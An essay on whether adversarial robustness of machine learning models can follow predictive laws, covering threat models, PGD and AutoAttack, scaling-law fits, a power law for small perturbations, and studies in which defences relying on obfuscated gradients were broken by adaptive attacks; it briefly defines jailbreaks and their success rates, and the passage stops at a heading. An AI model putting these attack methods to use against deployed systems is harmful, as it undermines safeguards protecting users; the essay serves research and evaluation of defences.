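# Whether machine learning robustness can have predictive laws

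## What robustness means and what would count as a law

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters on example data until most of the outputs are correct. Models that do very well on ordinary inputs often fail on altered ones, even when the change is too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

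Researchers have developed most defences by trial and error. Someone proposes a defence, others attack it, and the field keeps the few that survive. Older branches of engineering can often predict failure in advance. A structural engineer, for example, can calculate the load at which a beam will fail before anyone builds the bridge. It is an open question whether a similar formula could predict a model's resistance to attack before anyone has attacked it. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as an attack and what counts as a law.

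### An image and a coin flip

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known image case by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. They calculated the pattern from the workings of GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The pattern changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, and to a person the altered copy looks the same as the original. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the picture.

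With language models, the alteration is usually visible but irrelevant to the task. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added unrelated sentences to the end of mathematics problems. One problem asks for the chance of at least ten heads in twelve coin flips, given that the first two are heads. The other ten flips must then yield at least eight heads, which happens in 56 of 1,024 cases, or 7/128. The model DeepSeek V3 answered the original problem correctly, but it answered 7/32 when the problem was followed by a sentence about how much cats sleep.

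It is harder to say how much such sentences hurt in general. According to the abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the usual chance of a wrong answer, but the paper's results show a factor of 1.0 (no effect) on the stronger model, DeepSeek R1, and 1.24 on a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The big effect comes from pooling, where a problem counts as broken if any one of three added sentences leads the model to a wrong answer. Counted this way, R1's error rate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the model also has three chances to fail instead of one. If 1.5% is the error rate of a single run, and runs fail independently, three runs with nothing added would give 1 − 0.985³, or about 4.4%. Runs on the same problem are surely not independent, so that figure is too high, but it suggests how much the result can depend on how failures are counted.

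### What the attacker may do

An attacker who swapped the panda for a photograph of a real gibbon would have shown nothing about the classifier's robustness. A threat model states what an attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The same problem applies to laws at least as much as to defences.

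Much of the research on images uses one threat model on one dataset. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the limit 8/255, or about 3% of the range. They call this an ℓ∞ limit because it caps the largest single change and does not limit how many values change. Even if only whole-number changes are allowed, each value has 17 options, and the number of permitted versions of one image has about 3,780 digits, far too many versions for anyone to check.

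In this threat model, the attacker tries to cause any wrong label and knows everything about the model, including its design. Researchers call this level of knowledge white-box. Carlini and colleagues take the assumption from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even when its design is public. They also want every defence tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that particular defence.

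The figure of 8/255 is a disputed convention. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of this size are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on such small images do not carry over well to larger ones. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but say that a model that fails under such a narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under a realistic one. That seems right, but success under the narrow threat model does not imply success under a realistic one. A law fitted at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is therefore established only for small images and small changes.

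### The min-max formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single expression:

```
min_θ  E_(x,y)~D  [ max_(δ in S)  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The input is x, its correct label is y, and δ is the attacker's change to x. S is the set of permitted changes, which on CIFAR-10 means every δ whose entries all lie between −8/255 and 8/255. The model's parameters are θ, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output for x + δ gets further from y. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a permitted change can cause on one image. E averages this maximum over pairs of images and labels from D, the data distribution. The outer minimum represents training, which looks for the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

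Adversarial training is the practical version, in which the trainer attacks each batch of inputs and then trains the model on the attacked copies. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a form of it that needed little compute, using a single-step attack on handwritten digits, and the error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

If the loss in the formula were near zero, no permitted attack would work. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point among the permitted changes. Each step calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each colour value would raise the loss, then moves all the values a little in the direction that raises it. It then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, which is the "projection", and repeats until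 the loss stops rising.

Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find anything much worse. They allowed that isolated worse points might exist, and a search that finds no adversarial example does not show that there is none.

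### What the instruments measure

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Ideally this would be the worst possible attack, but *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the exact figure is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks. Any real attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower the figure. A certified defence, which has a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, gives a lower bound. A model whose true robust accuracy is 50% might score 60% under a weak attack and have a certified accuracy of only 30%.

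Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to make upper bounds from different laboratories comparable. It is a fixed suite of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs, without gradients. The suite passes an image to the next attack only when the previous ones have failed, and an image counts as robust if it survives all four. When Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models, 13 of them lost over ten percentage points of robust accuracy. They offer it as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest attack possible.

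RobustBench is the public leaderboard that ranks models by their AutoAttack score, and it held over 120 evaluations when Croce and colleagues described it. Where some other attack has pushed a model's figure lower, the leaderboard shows the lower figure too. It excludes models on which standard attacks tend to misfire, such as those that behave randomly or that have zero gradients. The restriction is sensible, but any regularity among the entries is then a regularity among models that met the entry conditions. Nor is the reliability of a fixed suite settled: Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, lists it as a point on which the literature contradicts itself, because new attacks can reverse the rankings. (RobustBench also has tables for natural damage to images, with no attacker at work. That belongs to the wider problem of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a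 model later meets.)

Work on language models more often reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted targets on which an attack works. ASR@N is the share on which it works within N attempts per target. The attack is typically a jailbreak, an input that makes a language model produce what its makers trained it to refuse, and a person or another model judges whether it succeeded. For image classifiers, if the attacker targets only images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times (1 − ASR), so 90% accuracy and an ASR of 30% give 63% robust accuracy.

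Jailbreak rates are harder to compare. Talluri names shared benchmarks, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, but studies don't have to use them, and two published rates may differ in their targets, judge and number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity in a population. On this view, two rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the rates measure them validly. For example, a rate after one attempt with a strict judge and a rate after a hundred attempts with a lenient judge estimate different quantities, regardless of the models tested.

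### Fitting a curve

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to quantities such as its size, training data or compute (usually FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used). The most common form is the power law, y = c·x^k. Taking logarithms gives log y = log c + k·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope k when both axes are logarithmic.

Suppose someone trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures their error under attack (100% minus robust accuracy). The numbers are invented.

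| Compute | Measured error | Plain power law | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 56% | 56.4% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 40% | 39.9% | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | none yet | 28.2% | 29.3% |
| 1,000,000 | none yet | 10.0% | 14.3% |
| 1,000,000,000 | none yet | 3.5% | 9.9% |

The plain law is the best straight line through the logarithms of the three measurements. Its slope is −0.15, so a hundredfold increase in compute halves the error. The other law is y = 8 + 72·x^(−0.176), where the constant 8 is the irreducible error, the percentage that remains however much compute one adds. Both fit the measurements to within half a point. The lower rows are extrapolation, prediction outside the range of the data used for the fit, and there the two laws diverge because error in the plain law keeps falling toward zero. At 1,000 units they are still only about a point apart, and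 one noisy measurement might not separate them. The measured errors also span only a factor of two, a range over which many curves look straight.

### Three grades of regularity

Both formulas in the table only describe existing data, which makes them the lowest grade of regularity. They contradict each other on every important point, and we cannot use the data to choose between them.

The next grade is a curve that predicts held-out results, which are results not used to fit it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such a curve to adversarially trained image classifiers. In its basic form the loss is A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the irreducible loss. Two more constants adjust B and E for the quality of the training images, which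 came from image generators. They fitted the formula to models trained on images from four generator settings, and it then predicted the loss for two others. One was close in quality to settings already in the fit, but the other produced clearly worse images than any of the four, so predicting its loss is more impressive. The formula fitted poorly when they included the very worst setting, and they needed a more complicated one.

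The highest grade is a law derived from a mechanism, with stated limits of validity. Kepler found by fitting that the square of a planet's year grows as the cube of its distance from the sun. Newton derived the rule from gravitation, and his derivation also shows when it will be slightly off, such as when a planet is heavy enough to move the sun noticeably. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, describes the old hope that the study of society would also move from observation to empirical laws to theory. He thinks the analogy is too simple, since statistical laws allow fluctuations in a way that Kepler's do not, but he keeps the link to theory. He defines a statistical law as a function that people have proposed for many different settings, that has few parameters, and that plays an important role in a theory or model. The bell curve of human heights does not meet the last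 condition, because it has a trivial statistical explanation. A law that meets all three conditions can still turn out to be wrong.

Four tests help grade a proposed law of robustness. A curve that fails all four can still describe its data. The highest grade requires a mechanism as well as passing the tests.

1. Few free parameters. With enough adjustable constants a formula will fit anything. Altmann puts the usual ceiling at three. The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted has seven, though they had 40 training runs for the first five, so this is a matter of degree.
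2. Success on unseen cases. The further these lie from the fitted data, the more a success is worth. In the invented table a correct prediction at 1,000 units would prove little, and one at 1,000,000 would rule out one of the two formulas.
3. Stability when the model or the attack changes. A stronger attack raises the measured error of every model. If it multiplies all the errors by the same factor, the line on logarithmic axes moves up and keeps its slope, and the exponent survives. If it hurts the best models most, the old slope was a fact about the old attack. Physicists use the word universality for the ambitious version of this test, the same law holding across systems that differ in their details.
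4. A stated range of validity: which threat model, which data, which kind of model, how much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues name theirs, a single family of networks (WideResNets) on CIFAR-10, and ask for tests on other models and datasets. Without such a statement a failed prediction is hard to interpret, because the law's defenders can always reply that it never applied to that case.

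## The case that robustness can have laws like those of physics

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a 2007 paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. In his speech he said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. Alchemists made real discoveries by trial and error without knowing why their methods worked, and Rahimi thought that people who trained neural networks were in much the same position. He also complained of "brittle optimization techniques" used on "loss surfaces we don't understand", according to *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017), a forum post that collects lines from the speech.

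Yann LeCun of Facebook replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but said that inventing new methods and tricks is also an important goal, and that in the history of technology, working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He compared researchers who stick to methods they understand to someone looking for lost car keys under a streetlight. A later commentary, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), took its title from this comparison.

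The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they had used "alchemy" to mean a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. Rahimi was mostly worried about the stakes. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that alchemy is fine "if you're building photo-sharing services". In 2018, he and several colleagues proposed modest remedies that were good laboratory practice rather than a theory: removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, and running basic sanity tests on the results.

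LeCun's history also gives some reason to expect a theory eventually, since engineers built steam engines before anyone had developed thermodynamics. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* likens cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. This comparison is closer to robustness because cryptographers also face attackers who adapt. They still developed a theory, although it consists of definitions and proofs rather than fitted curves.

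### Learning as a kind of mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is emerging. They accept much of Rahimi's diagnosis, writing that work with large models "remains more alchemy than science". But they think the pieces of a science, which they call learning mechanics, already exist.

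Simon and colleagues are optimistic in part because experimenters can observe so much of deep learning. Physicists had to infer the equations of motion from observations, whereas a deep learning programmer writes the equations down, and can then record every parameter at every step and repeat the run with one thing changed. The obstacle is that billions of parameters influence each other. Physicists have dealt with similar complexity in gases. The gas laws relate pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules. Simon and colleagues expect the laws of learning to concern similar aggregates, such as the average loss over many inputs.

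The analogy with mechanics is fairly literal. During training, a model moves through the space of parameter values as an object moves through physical space. The gradient of the loss acts like a force, and training settles in low regions of the loss as a ball settles in a valley. Simon and colleagues want laws that follow from the training rule, make numerical predictions and have explicit limits of validity. Such laws would be close to the highest grade of regularity described in the previous section.

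### Five strands of evidence

The first strand consists of models simple enough to solve exactly, like a weight on a spring in physics. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The network can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the matrices multiply each other. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that, for suitable starting values and uncorrelated inputs, the task splits into components that the network learns independently. With two layers and suitable units of time, the learned strength u of a component with true strength s follows du/dt = 2u(s − u). It grows slowly from near zero, then quickly, and levels off at s. A component twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn, so the network learns the main features of the task first. Researchers often see nonlinear networks learn simpler functions first too, though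 the exact solution does not cover them.

Physicists also simplify by letting a quantity go to infinity, and for neural networks that quantity is usually width, the number of units in a layer. Theorists found that infinitely wide networks behave in one of two ways, depending on how the output is scaled. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows both behaviors clearly in a network of 200 units, which learns to imitate a network of three. When the output is multiplied by 0.1, the weights of the 200 units grow and turn until they line up with those of the three. When it is multiplied by 30, the loss still falls but the weights hardly move.

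The third strand consists of empirical laws, the counterpart of Kepler's. The best known are the scaling laws, in which ordinary test loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Nobody can yet derive their exponents across realistic settings. Theorists have made more progress on a less famous regularity, which concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. When a typical network trains by gradient descent on all its data at once, with learning rate η, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there. With a learning rate of 0.02, it would level off near 100.

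A short calculation gives part of the explanation. On a parabola with curvature λ, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. On a true parabola, training would diverge. In a real network, the growing oscillations push the parameters toward flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Theorists have derived this correction and matched it to experiments. There is still no quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks. Even so, people found this regularity by measurement and then partly derived it, much as Newton derived Kepler's rule.

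Engineers choose settings called hyperparameters before training a network. One of these is the learning rate, whose best value normally falls as the network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. Theorists worked out how to scale hyperparameters with width so that the network keeps learning useful internal features. Under their scheme, μP, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant in tests on transformers, the design behind most language models. An engineer can therefore tune a small, cheap model and reuse the result on a large one.

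Finally, different systems often behave alike, which suggests that most of their details don't matter. Diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, produce nearly identical images from the same noise even when their designs are quite different. Simon and colleagues also point to networks whose internal representations grow more alike as the networks improve, though they admit that this similarity depends heavily on how it is measured.

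### Sceptics and critics

Simon and colleagues answer several arguments that such a theory is impossible or pointless. One is that theorists have tried for decades and failed. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are cheap and quick, and that major sciences took decades too. Another is that the solvable models are far too primitive to explain a large language model. They concede that a full explanation is a long way off, but say that partial theories such as μP are useful in the meantime. A third is that AI will work out the theory by itself. They answer that humans will probably still be involved, and that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can read.

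Critics of the paper find it easier to believe that some theory is possible than that it will be broad or useful. Their main complaint is that learning mechanics has mostly explained things people had already found. μP is the clearest exception, but people can also get much of it from experiments or a toy model. The complaint is serious because a proposed law must, among other things, succeed on unseen cases.

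Critics also doubt the breadth of the programme. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. Physics has not produced a formal theory of psychology, so learning mechanics may not produce a theory of jailbreaks, which are failures of behaviour. Some critics take the gap between theory and current language models as a sign that a theory of data is missing. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics and a theory of data are both necessary.

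The paper does not discuss adversarial examples, and none of its ten open problems concerns attacks. One of its goals is to provide foundations for AI safety work, but it puts accurate predictions of the average case ahead of guarantees about the worst case. An attacker looks for the worst case, so the evidence for learning mechanics supports laws of robustness only by analogy.

The analogy with physics is stronger than it first looks, though, because robust accuracy is itself an aggregate. In the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker maximizes the loss on each image, and those losses are then averaged over images. Similarly, a brittle rod breaks at its worst flaw, but engineers can still describe statistically how strength varies from rod to rod. A statistical law of this kind would be less useful against an attacker who can also choose which image to attack.

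### A power law for small changes

A month before Rahimi's speech, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues at Google Brain proposed a universal law for robustness in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017). They measured adversarial error, defined as ordinary accuracy minus accuracy under attack. A model that drops from 90% to 70% has an adversarial error of 20 points. They tracked how this error grows with ε, the size of the attacker's change on the scale from 0 to 255.

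Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues had used. It moves every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For small ε, the error followed a power law, A·ε^B, with B close to 1 in almost every case they tested. Their datasets included MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (a large set of photographs).

| Attack | Models and data | Exponent B |
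|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Large networks on ImageNet, ε below 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| FGSM | Small networks of many designs on MNIST | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| FGSM | A 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, ε up to 1 | 0.99 |
| FGSM | A network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels | 1.2 |
| FGSM with a limit on total change | A small network on MNIST | 1.1 |
| PGD, 20 steps | A small network on MNIST | 1.3 |
| One step toward the least likely class | Networks on ImageNet | 1.8 to 2.2 |
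| One step toward the least likely class | Networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The most surprising result comes from the network trained on shuffled labels. It had memorised labels unrelated to the images, yet its error on the training images grew in almost the same way. Whatever produces the exponent does not require the network to have learned anything true about digits.

Cubuk and colleagues explain the exponent by the spread of the model's scores. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. Let Δ be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. An attack succeeds when it closes this gap:

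```
gap after a change of size ε:   Δ − g·ε   (approximately)
the label flips when:           Δ ≤ g·ε
share of images that flip:      P(Δ ≤ g·ε) ≈ C·g·ε
```

The first line assumes the change is small enough that the scores shift in proportion to it. The rate at which the attack closes the gap, g, differs from image to image, but Cubuk and colleagues replace it with its average over the dataset, a step physicists call a mean-field approximation. They also assume that the runner-up is the class that overtakes the leader, which held in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50.

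The exponent of 1 comes from the last line. C is the density of images with a gap close to zero. Suppose 4% of images have a gap below 1 and 8% have a gap below 2, and the attack closes the gap by 10 for each unit of ε. Then an ε of 0.1 flips 4% of the images and an ε of 0.2 flips 8%, so doubling ε doubles the error.

This works only if C is neither zero nor infinite. To show why C should meet this condition, Cubuk and colleagues treat the class scores as independent random draws from one distribution. The chance that the second score lands within a short distance of the first is then proportional to that distance. The chance that the third score also lands there is proportional to the square of the distance, because two scores must fall in the same short stretch. In general, the density of the gap Δ between the first and the jth score is proportional to Δ^(j−2), which is constant for j =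 2. The gaps they measured in real networks fit this prediction well for the second-ranked class. For classes far down the ranking, the exponents were not the predicted whole numbers, probably because real scores are correlated.

So the law has a mechanism, which few regularities in this field have, but the mechanism requires only a weak assumption. Any smooth distribution of gaps that does not vanish at zero gives a straight line near zero, because any smooth curve looks straight from close up. This resembles Altmann's example of human heights, where a bell curve has a trivial statistical explanation. The derivation also doesn't explain why the factor A differs between robust and fragile models. At ε = 0.2, the ImageNet models lost between 10 and 25 points.

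The exponent, B, also differs for some attacks. Making the perturbation ten times larger multiplies the error by ten if B = 1 and by a hundred if B = 2. Cubuk and colleagues call the exponent for the least-likely-class attack anomalous and do not derive it.

A bigger problem is that the power law covers only very small changes to an image. On ImageNet it holds for ε below 0.2, but an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store a change smaller than 1, so saving the altered picture would round the attack away. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8, forty times 0.2. At larger sizes the error flattens out, and Cubuk and colleagues suspect a different mechanism there.

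The ranking of models in the small range does not hold in the larger one. At ε = 0.2, NASNet-A, an ordinary network, had a lower adversarial error than two adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training did help against changes between 0.2 and 32, the range where a defender would want it to help.

Cubuk and colleagues also tested the mechanism by adding a term to the loss that rewards confident outputs, in order to widen the gaps. The gaps widened, the exponents of their distribution stayed the same, and the networks resisted white-box attacks better. They did not resist attacks prepared without access to the model significantly better. Wider gaps alone are not enough to make a network more robust, because doubling every score doubles both Δ and g, so the same change to the input still flips the label.

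Their other experiments, at the usual limit of 8, suggest a looser regularity. They briefly trained 9,360 networks of different designs and found that accuracy under attack rose strongly with ordinary accuracy and only weakly with the number of parameters. Yet networks with more than 85% ordinary accuracy differed by up to 22 points in accuracy under attack. After full training, the best design from a second search matched the accuracy under PGD attack of the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained (50.1% against 50.0%), and its ordinary accuracy was higher (93.2% against 87.3%). A law based on size alone would not predict this kind of gain. Simon and colleagues, who collect universal phenomena, do not cite the paper.

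### When the training recipe changes

A general objection to scaling laws is that a fitted law describes one training recipe, meaning one family of models, one kind of data and one procedure. When engineers change the recipe to get a better design, the old constants may stop applying.

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of 13 models against release date and fitted two joined straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

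Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should therefore fall by less each year.

This does not refute the scaling laws, because they relate loss to compute and the plot relates loss to dates. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more mundane explanation for much of the kink, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as an established fact. It seems plausible, but the plot does not include compute, so it cannot show whether OpenAI moved faster along the old scaling curve or shifted to a lower one.

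Another limitation of pretraining loss is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. He still regards loss as an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this forecast requires the new model's loss, which a law fitted to the old training recipe may predict incorrectly.

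The same difficulty applies to fitted laws for adversarial training, including the curve that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to one family of networks. A better training recipe might lower the whole curve without changing its exponent, in which case a few training runs would be enough to locate the new curve. If the exponent also changes, the old fit is of little use for extrapolation. The power law of Cubuk and colleagues is an example of the first case, since its exponent was about the same for ordinary and adversarially trained networks while its factor A varied. But a law of robustness also assumes a particular attack, and defenders can't control when attackers change theirs.

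## The case that attackers and unclear goals prevent such laws

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, compared the scientist's opponent with the chess player's in his 1950s book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, using the image of two devils. The Augustinian devil is only disorder and our ignorance. It may be very hard to understand, but once a scientist has understood it, it stays understood. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so it hides its policy and changes it as soon as someone begins to see through it. Wiener thought that physicists face only the Augustinian devil. They can take their time because nature won't discover their methods and change in response.

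People who attack machine learning models do switch. The central argument against laws of robustness starts from this difference:

1. Researchers fit a law of robustness to measurements, and every measurement comes from particular attacks.
2. People designed those attacks for the models and defences that existed at the time.
3. Defenders who trust the law will build what it recommends, and attackers will then study what the defenders have built.
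4. Some attackers will find attacks unlike those behind the measurements.
5. The old measurements give no assurance that the law will hold under the new attacks.

This shows only that a law may fail, not that it must. An exponent can stay the same if a new attack worsens every model's results by the same factor. The argument's strength therefore depends on how often new attacks have overturned old results, and on how unevenly they affected different models.

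### An older dispute in computer security

Computer security researchers debated this question before adversarial examples were widely known. The US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether cyberspace has "laws of nature". JASON's *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010) concluded that it has none of the kind found in physics, chemistry or biology. People built all of cyberspace, so it puts few constraints on attackers or defenders, and attacks evolve partly in response to defences. JASON also warned that security metrics don't reflect a new kind of attack until someone has observed it.

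One of their examples is the ordinary door lock. Most common locks had always been vulnerable to a simple technique called lock bumping, but this hardly mattered until the technique became popular in about 2005. A curve fitted to burglaries before then would not have predicted the change, even with good data on locks.

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, agree that searching for laws like those of physics will probably be fruitless. But they reject the idea that adaptive opponents put security beyond scientific method. Pathogens evolve too, and biologists still make and test predictions about them. Spring, Moore and Pym, in *Practicing a Science of Security*, respond to five common complaints that security is not or cannot be a science, and trace many of them to a school of philosophy whose views later scholars have largely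 modified or rejected. On either account, researchers can study robustness scientifically. The dispute is over whether they should expect lasting laws or findings more like those of agriculture, where, as JASON point out, farmers control a pest for a while and then it comes back.

### Defences that hid the slope

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) contains the best-known count of failed defences. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

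Gradient-based attacks such as PGD use the gradient of the loss to find changes to an image that increase the loss. The seven defences blocked the standard attack by disrupting this gradient, but adversarial examples still existed within the permitted limit. Some defences put the image through a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so that the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. A third kind ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

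One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers tested the defence alone and with adversarial training. The table gives their results and some others, alongside the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured at the same attack size.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy under attack, original test | Accuracy under attack, retest |
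|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The second row matters most for anyone who wants to fit a law. Plain adversarial training, one of the two defences in the group that did not hide gradients, kept its claimed robustness, which Athalye and colleagues list as 47%. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training seemed to raise robustness by more than 30 points under the old attack but lowered it by 17 under the new one, so a curve fitted to the old results would have given the encoding's effect the wrong sign.

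The designers of random resizing considered a stronger attack on their defence but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues later carried out an attack of that kind and reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of hidden gradients, all of them results that shouldn't occur if an attack is working properly. For example, an attacker who knows everything about a model should do at least as well as one who knows nothing, and an attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test. They argue that a defence can show none of the five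 signs and still owe its apparent robustness to hidden gradients.

### Thirteen more

The obvious remedy was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, and researchers quickly adopted it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way by their designers rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the better-tested defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from recent leading conferences. They got around all of them, although almost all had come with an adaptive test.

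Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools in their attacks, and most of the attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. The designers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. In most cases accuracy under the new attack fell to that of a model without the defence. Several designers had combined their idea with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had been. When Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers, all but one group replied, and those who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

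Tramèr and colleagues picked papers that illustrated different ideas rather than a random sample, so their result of thirteen out of thirteen can't be used to estimate what share of defences fail. They say they did not drop any defence after seeing the results. The same few people also appear repeatedly in this record. Nicholas Carlini, for example, is an author of both studies and of the 2019 guidelines on evaluation. This matters little for the counts, since the attack code is public, but it is a reason to look for other researchers' views on what the counts mean.

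Adversarial training survived the attacks that broke other defences in 2018. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their curve only to adversarially trained models, so most of the broken defences have no bearing on it. However, Talluri cites work by Li and others which found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can also hide gradients at certain settings of batch size and learning rate. Anyone fitting a law to such models would have to check each training run for hidden gradients.

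Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. AI agents have since begun to do some of this work. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified, contest-style tasks but only 13% of tasks with real code, while another model scored 54% and 21%. Coding agents have improved since then, so these figures are probably well below what agents can do now. If adaptive attacks took less work, defenders could test their defences honestly more easily, but results obtained with older attacks would also stop holding sooner.

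### Why a weak test flatters a defence

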